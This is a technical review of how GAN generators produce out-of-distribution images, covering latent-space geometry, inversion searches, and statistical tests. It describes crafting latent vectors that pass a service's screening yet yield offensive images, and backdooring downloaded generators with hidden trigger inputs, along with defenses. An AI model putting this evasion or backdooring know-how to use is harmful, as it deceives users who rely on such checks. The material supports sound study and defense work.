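# Out-of-distribution outputs of generative adversarial networks: how they arise, how they are detected, and what they show about trusting a generator

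## What a GAN generator is, and what counts as out of distribution

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other so that one of them learns to produce data resembling a given collection. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, a sound or a simulated measurement. The discriminator receives real and generated examples and estimates the probability that each is real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. After training, most users discard the discriminator and keep the generator, which produces each new example in a single pass.

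A trained generator can also produce outputs far from anything in its training set. A person may find one by searching for an input that yields it, or one may appear among ordinary random samples. Anyone who relies on generated data has to judge how likely such outputs are and whether any available check would catch them.

GANs led image generation for several years, but diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, have taken over general text-to-image generation, along with the closely related flow-matching models that *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) studies. GANs are still used where speed matters or the task is narrow, such as enlarging photographs, synthesizing speech waveforms and replacing slow physics simulations. Newer systems also use adversarial training. A diffusion model needs many passes to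 make one image, so developers train a second network to reach a similar result in one pass, and many add a discriminator whose loss penalizes images that it can tell from real ones. The resulting one-step generator maps noise directly to an image, as a GAN generator does, so the distinctions below apply to it too.

### The training objective

Call the generator $G$ and the discriminator $D$. The generator's input is a latent vector $z$, a list of usually 100 to 512 numbers. During training, and in normal use afterwards, the software draws $z$ at random from a fixed distribution $p_z$, the prior, which is usually a standard Gaussian. Goodfellow and colleagues set the two networks the following problem:

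$$\min_G\,\max_D\,\Big(\underset{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}{\mathbb{E}}\log D(x)\;+\;\underset{z\sim p_z}{\mathbb{E}}\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\Big)$$

The left-hand average is high when the discriminator scores real examples near 1, and the right-hand average is high when it scores generated examples near 0. Training alternates between adjusting $D$ to raise the sum and adjusting $G$ to lower it. $G$ appears only in the right-hand term, so the generator never receives a training image and learns about the data only through the discriminator's gradient.

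In practice, most people change the generator's objective. Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated examples with near certainty, so $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ is almost flat and the generator gets hardly any gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same fixed point but much stronger gradients early in training.

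They also proved what the ideal outcome looks like. Write $p_g$ for the distribution of generated examples. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

Substituting this into the objective gives a generator loss of $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are equal. At the optimum, the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, and neither assumption holds for real networks.

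Even if they did, large parts of the generator's behavior would remain undetermined, because the objective averages over samples. A latent vector that the prior almost never yields contributes almost nothing to the average, so training hardly constrains what $G$ does with it. Similarly, the formula for $D^*$ fixes the discriminator's score only where real or generated examples occur.

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) gives good reason for caution about using the discriminator as a general judge of realism. The researchers tested the discriminators of their large image GANs on real photographs. Accuracy was above 98% on photographs from the training set but only 50% to 55% on held-out photographs, which is close to guessing. They concluded that the discriminator had memorized the training set.

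### Range, induced distribution and data distribution

Much confusion about GANs comes from mixing up the generator's range, its induced distribution and the data distribution. The range is every output the generator can produce from some allowed input, however improbable that input is. The induced distribution, $p_g$ above, describes how often different outputs appear when $z$ is drawn from the prior. A GAN provides no formula for $p_g(x)$, so researchers can draw as many samples as they like but can't read off how probable a particular image is. The data distribution is the one real examples come from. It is unknown, and researchers can only estimate it from a finite training set.

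A one-dimensional example shows how far apart the range and the induced distribution can lie. Let $z$ be a single standard Gaussian number, let all the real data sit at −2 and +2, and let the generator be

$$G(z) = 2\tanh(1000z) + 0.01z.$$

The hyperbolic tangent rises from −1 to +1, with nearly all of the rise within a few thousandths of zero. The term $0.01z$ grows without limit in both directions, so the range of $G$ is the whole real line. Yet about 99.8% of random samples land within 0.05 of −2 or +2, so the generator would look excellent on a histogram.

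The generator outputs 7 only at $z = 500$, which is 500 standard deviations from the mean. Random sampling will never produce that input, but someone who can choose $z$ can enter it directly. The generator outputs 0, halfway between the two data points, at $z = 0$, where the prior's density is highest. Outputs near 0 are rare only because the generator is so steep in the gap between the data points. Fewer than two samples in a thousand are more than 0.05 away from both data points, and practically all of those lie in the gap. Checking that an input is ordinary therefore does not establish that its output is in distribution.

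This generator is contrived, but the problem it has with the gap is general. A continuous function maps a connected set of inputs to a connected set of outputs, so if the real data fall into separate pieces, a single continuous generator that reaches more than one piece must also produce something in between. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh, 2018) uses a similar example, with data at −2 and +2 and a uniform prior between −1 and 1.

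The support of a distribution is the region where it has probability. A Gaussian prior gives some density to every input, so the strict support of the induced distribution is essentially the generator's entire range, which in the example above is the whole line. This makes the strict definition useless for judging a generator. In practice, people who measure support mean the region in which nearly all samples fall, and they estimate it from samples.

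### Three kinds of out-of-distribution output

An out-of-distribution output is a generator output with negligible probability under the training data's distribution. Researchers also call such outputs "out-domain" or "off-manifold". Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, use a narrower definition. The output must be very improbable under the target data's distribution, and its latent vector must look enough like a draw from the prior to pass a statistical test. The second condition makes sense for their purpose, which was to study attacks, but it is too restrictive for judging a generator, because bad outputs from implausible latent vectors are still worth knowing about.

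Neither definition is easy to apply. With continuous data, each individual image has probability zero, so "negligible probability" has to refer to density or to a small region around the image. The data distribution is also unknown. Researchers therefore use clear cases, such as an image of a car from a generator trained on faces.

Such outputs arise in three ways, and the evidence about each is of a different sort.

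- **Outputs found by search.** Someone picks a target and adjusts the input until the output comes as close to it as possible, a procedure called inversion. Success shows that the range extends near the target. It gives no information about how often the generator would produce such a thing unprompted.
- **Outputs that appear in ordinary sampling.** Nobody is looking for them. The software draws $z$ from the prior in the normal way and the result belongs to no part of the data, like the values near 0 in the example. Here the frequency is the thing to measure.
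- **Outputs for conditions outside the training range.** A conditional generator receives, besides $z$, a label, an image or a physical quantity stating what to produce. Suppose its training data cover energies from 10 to 100 units and a user asks for 200.

For a conditional generator, the output and its condition must be judged together. Given a condition of 200, the generator may return a normal-looking example of what happens at 100. That output alone has ordinary probability under the training data, so a test that inspects only outputs will pass it, but its pairing with the condition 200 has no probability under the training data.

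Mode collapse is a separate failure, in which the generator covers only some of the modes. A mode is a region where the data are concentrated, such as one digit or one kind of object. Goodfellow and colleagues called this failure "the Helvetica scenario" and warned that a generator trained too long without updates to the discriminator maps too many values of $z$ to the same output. Khayatkhoei and colleagues use "mode dropping" when the generator misses any part of the data and keep "mode collapse" for the extreme case in which the generator produces only a small part of one piece of the data. Many other writers use "mode collapse" for both.

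A generator trained on handwritten digits that produces only flawless 1s has collapsed badly, but all its outputs are in distribution. Missing modes lower recall, while out-of-distribution outputs lower precision. The two failures can trade off against each other. Khayatkhoei and colleagues argue that a generator that must bridge the gaps between separate pieces of the data can reduce the bridging by dropping some pieces. A generator may therefore produce few out-of-distribution outputs because it covers the data poorly.

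The similar phrase "training collapse" has a different meaning. Brock and colleagues use it for the point in a long training run when the whole process breaks down, and they took their published scores from copies of the networks saved just before that point.

### Four generators that recur in the evidence

*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) introduced DCGAN, a deep convolutional GAN designed to make training stable. Its generator takes 100 numbers from a uniform distribution and outputs a 64×64 image, with a final function that keeps every pixel value between −1 and 1. A color image of that size has 12,288 numbers, so the range of a DCGAN is at most a 100-dimensional surface in a 12,288-dimensional space and cannot contain every image. Experiments are needed to find out how many images it passes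 close to.

Progressive GAN, from *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017), starts training on 4×4 images and fades in more layers stage by stage until it reaches 1024×1024. Its latent vectors are points on a sphere in 512 dimensions.

BigGAN, developed by Brock and colleagues, is a family of conditional generators that take a class label and produce images like the varied photographs in ImageNet, at up to 512×512 pixels. At 128×128, it lowered the best Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) on ImageNet from 18.65 to 7.4. FID compares the mean and covariance of image features in real and generated sets, and lower is better.

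Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced StyleGAN in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. It has several input spaces. An eight-layer "mapping network" turns the latent vector $z$, 512 numbers in Z space, into another 512-number vector $w$, in W space. An 18-layer "synthesis network" then builds the image from a learned constant, and at each layer $w$ sets the scale and offset of the image features. In normal use all the layers receive the same $w$, an input that *Prior Image-Constrained Reconstruction using Style-Based Generative Models* (2021) describes as a stack of identical copies. W+ space instead gives each of the 18 layers its own 512-number vector, 9,216 numbers in all. Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, searched W+ because they could not easily reproduce given photographs from Z or W.

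W has no fixed prior, and ordinary sampling reaches only the points in it that the mapping network produces. Karras and colleagues note that W may contain other regions, even on a straight line between two of these points, that the synthesis network renders badly. This is consistent with their measurements of how abruptly the image changes under a small step in W, which averaged 195.9 for steps at points the mapping network produced and 234.0 for steps anywhere along the lines between them.

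The evidence for W+ is rougher. During training, Karras and colleagues generated some images from two latent vectors, one for the early layers and one for the late ones, and they then tested the network with up to four. When 90% of the images generated in training were mixed this way, FID rose from 4.40 with one vector to 5.11 with two, 6.88 with three and 9.03 with four. Without any mixing in training, FID with four vectors was 17.41. All of these vectors came from the mapping network, whereas a search through W+ can choose 18 vectors that the mapping network would never output.

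### Why Gaussian latent vectors lie near a shell

Searching through Z requires knowing what a typical input looks like, and intuition from low dimensions is misleading here. Most draws from a one-dimensional standard Gaussian fall close to zero, but essentially none do in 512 dimensions.

The squared length of $z$ is the sum of its 512 squared coordinates. Each averages 1, so the sum averages 512, and the length is close to $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$. The sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \cdot 512} = 32$. Near 512, changing the sum by one unit changes its square root by about $1/(2 \cdot 22.6)$, so the length has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Nearly every draw therefore has a length between 20.5 and 24.7. *Diamond in the rough* (2021) gives a short proof for any large number of dimensions $n$, with mean length about $\sqrt{n - 1/2}$ and variance tending to 1/2. The shell where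 most draws lie keeps about the same thickness as dimensions grow, as *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models* (2018) notes of what it calls the "soap bubble" effect, so it gets thinner only relative to its radius.

The density of the Gaussian is nonetheless highest at the origin, but there is very little volume near it. The amount of space at distance $r$ grows as $r^{511}$ while the density falls as $e^{-r^2/2}$, and their product peaks at $r = \sqrt{511}$, again about 22.6.

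A latent vector can thus have a high density and still be unlike any the generator was trained on. Averaging two random vectors can produce one. The midpoint of two independent 512-number draws has a length near 16, more than nine standard deviations inside the shell. *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) pointed out the problem for 100 dimensions, where lengths cluster around 10, and showed DCGAN images that grow weak toward the middle of a straight path between two inputs. It proposed following an arc along the sphere instead.

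Brock and colleagues found that they could improve BigGAN's individual images by redrawing every coordinate of $z$ whose magnitude exceeded a threshold, though the images became less varied. This "truncation trick" pulls inputs toward the origin. With a threshold of 1, a 512-number vector would have a length of about 12. Many of their trained models did not work well with truncation, and some of the larger ones produced saturated, distorted images. Only 16% of models trained in the standard way worked well with it, compared with 60% of those trained with an added penalty that discouraged similarity between the filters in the generator's layers. Moving toward the "most likely" input is therefore a departure from training, and whether it helps or harms the images depends on the generator.

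*Latent Variables on Spheres for Autoencoders in High Dimensions* (2019) describes how StyleGAN rescales every $z$ in Z to a fixed length before using it, so a longer or shorter vector in the same direction gives the same image. StyleGAN does not rescale vectors in W this way.

A test for suspicious inputs also has to check how the coordinates are distributed, because length alone is a weak check. A vector of 512 ones has a length of 22.6, which puts it exactly on the shell, but a random draw is extremely unlikely to look like it. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) tested constant vectors like this, scaled to the most likely length, and generation failed.

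## Searching the latent space for an output the generator was not trained to make

Most people who use inversion, the search for an input that reproduces a given target, want to edit photographs. Once they have a latent vector that reproduces a portrait, they can shift it slightly and change the sitter's age or smile. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, write the problem as

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \ell(G(z), x),$$

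where $x$ is the target and $\ell$ measures how much two images differ. Optimization solves this for one image at a time: the software computes $G(z)$, measures the error, traces the error back through the frozen generator to see how each latent number affects it, and adjusts $z$. A second network, an encoder, can instead learn to guess $z$ from an image in a single pass. The guess is fast, but the reconstruction is usually worse, so some methods take the encoder's guess and then optimize it.

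Because the error is not a convex function of $z$, optimization can stop at a vector that is not the best one. A poor match may therefore mean only that the search missed a better vector.

The same procedure works when the target has nothing to do with the training data. In the earlier paper *Adversarial examples for generative models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) attacked variational autoencoders, which use an encoder to compress an image into a latent vector and then rebuild the image from that vector. They altered the input image so that the model rebuilt a different one. An ordinary GAN has no encoder, so Pasquini and colleagues searched the latent space directly.

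### The definition and the loss

In the attack scenario, a web service generates pictures from latent vectors that users supply. An attacker who has a copy of the generator looks for a vector that makes it produce something offensive, which the service may then store and show to others. The owner's only defense is to test each vector before running the generator.

This explains why their definition requires a plausible latent vector $\hat{z}$ as well as an improbable output $\hat{x} = G(\hat{z})$. The researchers estimated neither probability in their experiments. They took targets from unrelated datasets to make the output improbable, and they judged whether the latent vector was plausible with a hypothesis test that accepts a vector when its p-value is at least 0.05. A p-value is the chance that a vector drawn from the latent distribution would look at least this unusual, not the chance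 that this vector was drawn from that distribution.

The search minimizes a distance to the target image $\dot{x}$ plus a penalty on the latent vector:

$$L(\dot{x}, z) = d(\dot{x}, G(z)) + \rho(z), \qquad \rho(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \omega_i \left(\mu_Z(i) - \tilde{\mu}_z(i)\right)^2.$$

Here $\tilde{\mu}_z(i)$ is the $i$-th sample moment of the vector (the average of the $i$-th powers of its coordinates), $\mu_Z(i)$ is the corresponding moment of the prior, and $\omega_i$ is a weight. For a standard Gaussian, the first four moments are 0, 1, 0 and 3. The vector of 512 ones has a typical length for a draw from that prior, but its moments are 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the penalty would push the search away from it. Pasquini and colleagues matched four moments for a Gaussian prior and six for a uniform prior between −1 and 1. For the uniform prior, they also clipped every coordinate to that interval.

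The search starts from a random draw and repeats a small step. Pasquini and colleagues print the step as $z_{i+1} = z_i + \eta\nabla L$, with $\eta$ the step size. Following the gradient with a plus sign would increase the loss, so this is almost certainly a misprint for

$$z_{i+1} = z_i - \eta\,\nabla L(\dot{x}, z_i).$$

For the experiments they used Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each coordinate.

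They tried two distances. Mean squared error (MSE) compares the images pixel by pixel. Cross-entropy, computed after rescaling each image so that its values sum to one, ignores overall brightness and produced a good likeness in fewer steps. All the errors they report are MSE.

### How close the outputs came

Pasquini and colleagues trained DCGANs on three sets of 32×32 images: CIFAR10 (photographs in ten classes), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and ColorMNIST (handwritten digits that they put on randomly colored backgrounds). They trained one generator for each combination of dataset, latent vector length (100, 256 or 512) and prior (Gaussian or uniform), for a total of 18. The 128 target images were 32 each from Omniglot (handwritten characters), CelebA (faces), UT-Zap50K (shoes) and Tiny ImageNet (photographs from classes absent from CIFAR10).

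The table below shows the results for the Gaussian prior. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the mean squared error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values from 0 to 1, it equals $-10\log_{10}(\text{MSE})$, so a higher PSNR means a smaller error. Each PSNR in the table is calculated from the average MSE, not by averaging the PSNRs of individual images.

| Training set | Latent size | MSE with penalty | MSE without penalty | PSNR with penalty | PSNR without penalty |
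|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 100 | 0.010646 | 0.008881 | 19.7 dB | 20.5 dB |
| CIFAR10 | 256 | 0.005094 | 0.003902 | 22.9 dB | 24.1 dB |
| CIFAR10 | 512 | 0.003693 | 0.002710 | 24.3 dB | 25.7 dB |
| SVHN | 100 | 0.018569 | 0.011541 | 17.3 dB | 19.4 dB |
| SVHN | 256 | 0.011374 | 0.006970 | 19.4 dB | 21.6 dB |
| SVHN | 512 | 0.009474 | 0.005314 | 20.2 dB | 22.7 dB |
| ColorMNIST | 100 | 0.063097 | 0.040453 | 12.0 dB | 13.9 dB |
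| ColorMNIST | 256 | 0.052926 | 0.029160 | 12.8 dB | 15.4 dB |
| ColorMNIST | 512 | 0.043685 | 0.025855 | 13.6 dB | 15.9 dB |

The CIFAR10 generator with 512 latent dimensions did best, with a root-mean-square error of 0.061, or about 6% of the full brightness range. That is accurate enough to recognize a face or a shoe at 32×32 pixels. The ColorMNIST generator of the same size is off by 21%. The ColorMNIST generators did only a little better than a flat gray image, which has a mean squared error of 0.083 (a PSNR of 10.8 dB) when scored against pixel values spread evenly from 0 to 1. Pasquini and colleagues count these generators as failures, so their claim that a generator can reproduce "arbitrary" data is stronger than their own results support.

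The table for the uniform prior appears to contain a copying error. For CIFAR10, the rows for 100 and 256 latent numbers match to six decimal places, both with the penalty (0.012131) and without it (0.009354), although they describe separately trained networks. Every other generator improved markedly between those sizes, so the figures probably belong to the network with 100 latent numbers and the result for 256 is missing. The other uniform-prior results are close to the Gaussian ones. With 512 latent numbers and the penalty, the uniform-prior errors are 0.0036 for CIFAR10, 0.0083 for SVHN and 0.0379 for ColorMNIST.

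### What helped the search and what hindered it

The penalty made the match worse in every case. With the Gaussian prior, it raised the error by 20% (CIFAR10, 100 numbers) to 82% (ColorMNIST, 256 numbers). Pasquini and colleagues contrast this with inverting images like the training data, and conclude that using latent vectors similar to those from training has no significant benefit when the target is unlike that data. Still, the penalty raised the error by at most 2.6 dB, so a vector that passes the test can produce an image nearly as close to the target as an unrestricted vector can.

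Lengthening the latent vector from 100 to 512 numbers cut the Gaussian-prior error by 65% on CIFAR10, 49% on SVHN and 31% on ColorMNIST. Part of this reduction is expected from any map with more adjustable inputs. A 32×32 color image has 3,072 values, and even a linear map with 512 inputs can reach a 512-dimensional subspace of that space. Results on such small images therefore don't transfer directly to a generator that turns 512 numbers into a million pixels.

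Pasquini and colleagues attributed most of the difference between training sets to variety, which they measured as the Shannon entropy of a sample of training images. Error fell as entropy rose. This is plausible, since training a generator only to draw digits on plain backgrounds does little to teach it the textures of a shoe. But the experiment used only three training sets, which differ in much besides entropy, so it cannot separate the effect of pixel variety from that of, for example, the number of distinct shapes.

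Fixing the class, for example to "truck", made the search's matches to its targets worse but did not prevent out-domain outputs. The researchers repeated the search on ACGANs, conditional generators whose discriminator also predicts the class, trained on CIFAR10 and SVHN. They assumed that the owner chooses the class and the attacker can change only $z$. The search found an output for every target under each of the ten classes, and no class was notably safer. With 512 numbers in $z$ and a Gaussian prior, the error on CIFAR10 was 0.0091 (20.4 dB), about two and a half times that of the unconditional DCGAN.

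Pasquini and colleagues found that one family of generators, GANs with a ResNet architecture, had "an inherent difficulty" in producing out-domain examples, even after training on CIFAR10. In a ResNet, shortcut connections carry signals past some of the layers. The researchers suspected that this architecture was the cause, but they gave no error figures and didn't test the explanation.

A failed search is also weak evidence that an output is out of reach. In *The Devil is in the GAN*, Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) searched for an image they had planted in the generator, so they knew that an input for it existed. In one type of altered CIFAR10 generator, the known input reproduced the planted image with a squared error of 0.003, summed over all pixel values. A gradient search with five random restarts ended at 362.5 in the worst of five trials. The same search on an untouched generator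 reached 263.2 for that image. The researchers suspected that vanishing gradients had left the search with too little information to guide it. This might also explain the results for the ResNet GANs, but testing whether the search failed or the output was out of reach would take other search methods and many more starting points.

### What a test on the latent vector can and cannot detect

Pasquini and colleagues used the Anderson–Darling test to decide whether a vector looked like a genuine draw from the prior. The test treats the vector's coordinates as a sample of 100, 256 or 512 numbers and compares their cumulative distribution with the prior's, giving extra weight to the tails. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Shapiro–Wilk tests led to the same decisions. All 128 vectors passed for each of the nine DCGANs with a Gaussian prior.

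The test is weak because it uses only the histogram of a vector's coordinates, not their order. Each coordinate has its own effect on the image, so shuffling them moves the vector to a different point in the latent space and generally changes the output, but the test result stays the same. A vector of 512 distinct numbers has more than $10^{1166}$ orderings, all with the same test result.

A more thorough test of the same kind would still fail. Ordinary inputs can produce bad outputs, as in the earlier one-dimensional example, and the prior does not identify those inputs. The remaining option is to run the generator and inspect its output, which Pasquini and colleagues acknowledged a stronger defender could do.

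Their claim that the vectors are "statistically indistinguishable" from genuine ones is also doubtful, because the vectors pass too often. At a 5% significance level the test rejects one genuine vector in 20, so among 128 genuine vectors about six should fail. The probability that all 128 pass is

$$0.95^{128} \approx 0.0014.$$

Over the nine Gaussian-prior DCGANs there were 1,152 vectors and no failures, where genuine draws would have produced about 58.

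The penalty is the likely cause. In a genuine draw of 512 numbers, the sample moments vary around their theoretical values, with standard deviations of 0.044 for the mean, 0.063 for the average square and 0.43 for the average fourth power. The penalty pulls them all closer to those values than chance usually would. An owner who kept records could notice that the p-values were bunched near 1 instead of spread evenly between 0 and 1, but one who saw only a single vector and rejected only bad fits would miss this.

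Pasquini and colleagues' own checks show two more differences between the out-domain latent vectors and genuine random draws. For the Gaussian prior, the average square was slightly too high and the average fourth power slightly too low. In a two-dimensional map of latent vectors of size 100, most of the out-domain vectors spread out evenly, but those for Omniglot characters gathered in one region. A vector can therefore pass one test and still be distinguishable from a random draw. These differences would not protect a service for long, though, because a searcher could aim for the moments of a genuine random draw instead of the theoretical ones.

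### Plausible inputs that sampling almost never yields

Even if these vectors look like ordinary draws, the latent space is so large that ordinary sampling doesn't produce the same images even occasionally.

Take a typical 512-number vector $z_0$, with squared length 512, and draw a new vector $z$ from the Gaussian prior. The squared distance between them averages $512 + 512 = 1024$, so the two are usually about 32 apart. How likely is the new draw to land within half that distance, 16? Applying Markov's inequality to $e^{-t\|z - z_0\|^2}$ gives, for any $t > 0$,

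$$P(\|z - z_0\| \le 16) \;\le\; e^{256t}\,(1+2t)^{-256}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{512\,t}{1+2t}\right).$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{3}/2$, where it is about $10^{-86}$, and the true probability is even lower. Drawing a billion samples a second for the age of the universe would produce fewer than $10^{27}$ samples.

This holds for any typical $z_0$, including one that gives a good picture. Each vector drawn at random is equally isolated, just as every particular shuffle of a deck of cards is very improbable. The calculation therefore explains why nobody draws a particular searched-for vector by chance, but it can't be used to estimate how often the generator produces out-of-distribution outputs of any kind. That frequency depends on the total probability of all the regions that lead to such outputs.

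If $G$ is continuous, a small enough neighborhood of $\hat{z}$ maps to images close to $\hat{x}$, so these outputs come from regions rather than isolated points. A Gaussian prior gives each of these regions a nonzero probability. Rawat and colleagues prove a version of this for planted images, showing that if the planted image lies a fixed distance from the data, random sampling has a nonzero chance of producing something outside the data. The regions may also be large. In a Progressive GAN trained on faces, Pasquini and colleagues followed a straight line between two out-domain vectors and found no faces along it, though they show only one such line.

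Even a region that sounds large can have almost no probability in high dimensions. Rawat and colleagues give the example of the vectors whose coordinates are all positive. Their probability under the prior is one half in one dimension, but $2^{-128}$, about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, in 128 dimensions.

They also compared sampling with search, using as the target a colorful icon of a devil's face, chosen to be far from the training data. The generators were unmodified DCGANs with 100 latent numbers. On CIFAR10, the closest of one million random outputs had a summed squared error of 1,078, while gradient search found an output with an error of 263. On MNIST, the errors were 1,820 and 821. Search reached outputs that a large random sample missed, but neither generator came close to reproducing the icon. If pixel values ran from −1 to 1, as is standard for DCGANs, the CIFAR10 search error corresponds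 to about 0.021 on Pasquini and colleagues' scale, twice their average for a generator with the same latent size and prior.

### Penalties on the input since 2019

The same penalty is still in use, mostly in text-to-image and 3D generation with diffusion models. Users of these models often adjust the starting noise to raise a score, such as a program's rating of how attractive an image is. Without a penalty, the optimization finds noise that produces unnatural pictures with high scores. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) treats this as an out-of-distribution problem and adds a penalty for improbable noise, averaged over reorderings of the coordinates so that the result doesn't depend on any single ordering.

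Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) showed the weakness of moment penalties in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*. They used FLUX, a text-to-image model that can map noise to an image in one step, as a GAN does, but takes 65,536 input numbers. They started from a checkerboard pattern and used several penalties to push it toward Gaussian noise. After 10,000 steps with penalties on length, on mean and variance, or on the fourth moment, the numbers had a more Gaussian histogram, but the checkerboard was still plainly visible and image quality fell.

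Their new penalty combines the first two moments with the Fourier spectrum, which measures how much of the signal lies at each spatial frequency. Genuine noise spreads its power evenly over all frequencies, apart from random variation, while a repeating pattern concentrates it in a few. The new penalty removed the checkerboard. When they optimized images for an aesthetic score with no penalty, that score rose while two independent scores fell. With the new penalty, all three were higher than with any rival method. They caution that a low penalty does not guarantee that a vector is truly Gaussian. The fix is also less natural for a GAN, because its latent numbers usually have no spatial arrangement and therefore no spatial frequencies.

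*InpaintSLat* (2026) fills in missing parts of 3D objects. It penalizes the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of the optimized noise, which are nearly the same four quantities that Pasquini and colleagues used for the Gaussian prior. Without the penalty, the newly generated region became more distorted the longer the optimization ran.

The penalty probably helped in these cases, but failed to keep outputs in distribution in the earlier one, because the searches had different goals. Many realistic images have a high aesthetic score, so a penalty can steer the search toward one of them. If the target is a shoe and the generator was trained on house numbers, no in-distribution output matches the target, and the penalty changes only how ordinary the input looks.

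Later work supports this caution. *MIRA* (2025) constrains the images instead of the noise, arguing that penalties on the noise are "fundamentally insufficient" because two noise vectors can be close while the resulting image distributions are not. *NoiseTilt* (2026) objects more narrowly that such penalties encourage the properties of Gaussian noise but cannot guarantee them. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) reports that diffusion models edited to remove a concept could still reproduce images of it from latent vectors that were likely under the prior.

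### Generators altered before the user receives them

The out-of-distribution outputs discussed so far are side effects of normal training. Someone who supplies a generator can also plant them deliberately, so that a secret input gives a chosen output while other inputs give outputs that look normal. *BAAAN* (2020) demonstrated this for GANs, and Rawat and colleagues extended the work to already trained generators, including StyleGAN, and studied defenses. This is a risk for anyone who downloads a generator instead of training one.

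The usual quality checks do little to reveal a planted image. In Rawat and colleagues' experiments, the alterations hardly changed FID, and none of the million random outputs inspected resembled the planted image. If a supplier adds a separate path that activates only for the secret input, random sampling has essentially no chance of exposing it. The user then needs access to the network itself, where such a path is easy to see.

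Rawat and colleagues recommend combining several defenses:

- **Inspecting the network.** Warning signs include unusual parallel paths, far more capacity than the task needs, and units that stay inactive for all ordinary inputs.
- **Searching for suspect outputs.** The user chooses images that the generator should not be able to make and runs an inversion for each. Untouched generators reproduced the devil icon badly, so a near-perfect match is a strong sign of tampering.
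- **Pruning or retraining.** Removing the least active units, or training the generator further on its own normal outputs, may destroy the planted behavior. In a preliminary test on MNIST, removing half the units of one layer spoiled the planted image for three of four kinds of alteration and left ordinary outputs largely intact.
- **Securing the random numbers.** A supplier who can predict or control the random numbers may be able to trigger the planted output without choosing the input directly. An unusual prior that the supplier insists on is another reason for suspicion.

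No single defense detected every alteration. The altered StyleGAN's weights looked normal, and searching for the planted image seemed to be the only way to find it. That search requires the user to have some idea of what the image might be.

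## What changes when the search leaves the prior: StyleGAN and layer inversion

The DCGAN searches kept to latent vectors that looked like draws from the prior. In 2019, two research groups dropped that restriction and searched over numbers deeper inside the generator, in combinations that ordinary sampling never produces. This let a StyleGAN trained only on human faces produce recognizable cats, cars and paintings. The generator may have learned about more than faces, or the search may simply have been able to adjust enough numbers to make it produce almost any picture.

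### Eighteen vectors instead of one

Each StyleGAN layer produces a set of feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly some pattern is present at each place in the image. The vector $w$ sets one scale and one offset for each map. The early layers, with grids as small as 4×4, determine the large shapes, such as the position and angle of a head. The late layers, with grids up to 1024×1024, add color and texture.

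A search in W has to find one set of 512 numbers that gets both the shapes and the textures right. A search in W+ can use one vector for the early layers and quite different ones for the late layers, even if no single $w$ would produce that combination. It therefore comes close to many more images than a search in W does. It still can't match most images exactly, because it adjusts only 9,216 numbers and a 1024×1024 color image has 3,145,728 values.

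Abdal and colleagues ran the same search in W and got no reasonable results for a cat, a dog or a car. A search in W can also choose vectors that the mapping network never outputs, so this freedom alone was not enough, and the separate vectors made the difference.

### Drawing cats with a face generator

The generator came from training on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 aligned face photographs. Abdal and colleagues chose 25 target images in five classes: human faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings. For each target $x$ they minimized

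$$L(w) = \sum_{j=1}^{4}\frac{1}{N_j}\lVert F_j(G(w)) - F_j(x)\rVert_2^2 + \frac{1}{N}\lVert G(w)-x\rVert_2^2.$$

The first term is a perceptual loss, which compares the outputs $F_j$ of four layers of VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs, for the two images. Each output has $N_j$ numbers. The second term is the mean squared error over the $N$ pixel values. The search took 5,000 steps, or just under seven minutes, per image.

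The search needed both terms. With pixel error alone, it matched the general colors but missed the features of the non-face images, and its versions of the car and the painting drifted toward an average face.

The table below shows the average result for each class. The average code is the mean of the vectors that the mapping network outputs, and the distance is how far the code the search found is from that average. Abdal and colleagues started each search either from the average code or from random numbers between −1 and 1. The losses are in their own scaled units.

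| Target | Loss, average start | Distance, average start | Loss, random start | Distance, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.309 | 30.7 | 0.351 | 35.6 |
| Cats | 0.752 | 70.9 | 0.740 | 71.0 |
| Dogs | 0.922 | 74.8 | 0.845 | 75.1 |
| Cars | 1.390 | 82.5 | 1.269 | 82.6 |
| Paintings | 3.530 | 103.6 | 3.451 | 105.3 |

The face reconstructions were good, though slightly smoothed. The other classes were somewhat worse but still recognizable. Abdal and colleagues conclude that any type of image can be embedded, but 25 images is a small sample for such a broad claim.

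They also infer that faces form a single cluster around the average code, with other images scattered outside it. The searches from random starts support this. If the distance is measured over all 9,216 numbers, a random start lies on average at least $\sqrt{9216/3} \approx 55$ from the average code, yet the searches for faces ended at about 36. The loss did not reward a short distance, so it was fitting the faces that moved the search toward the average code.

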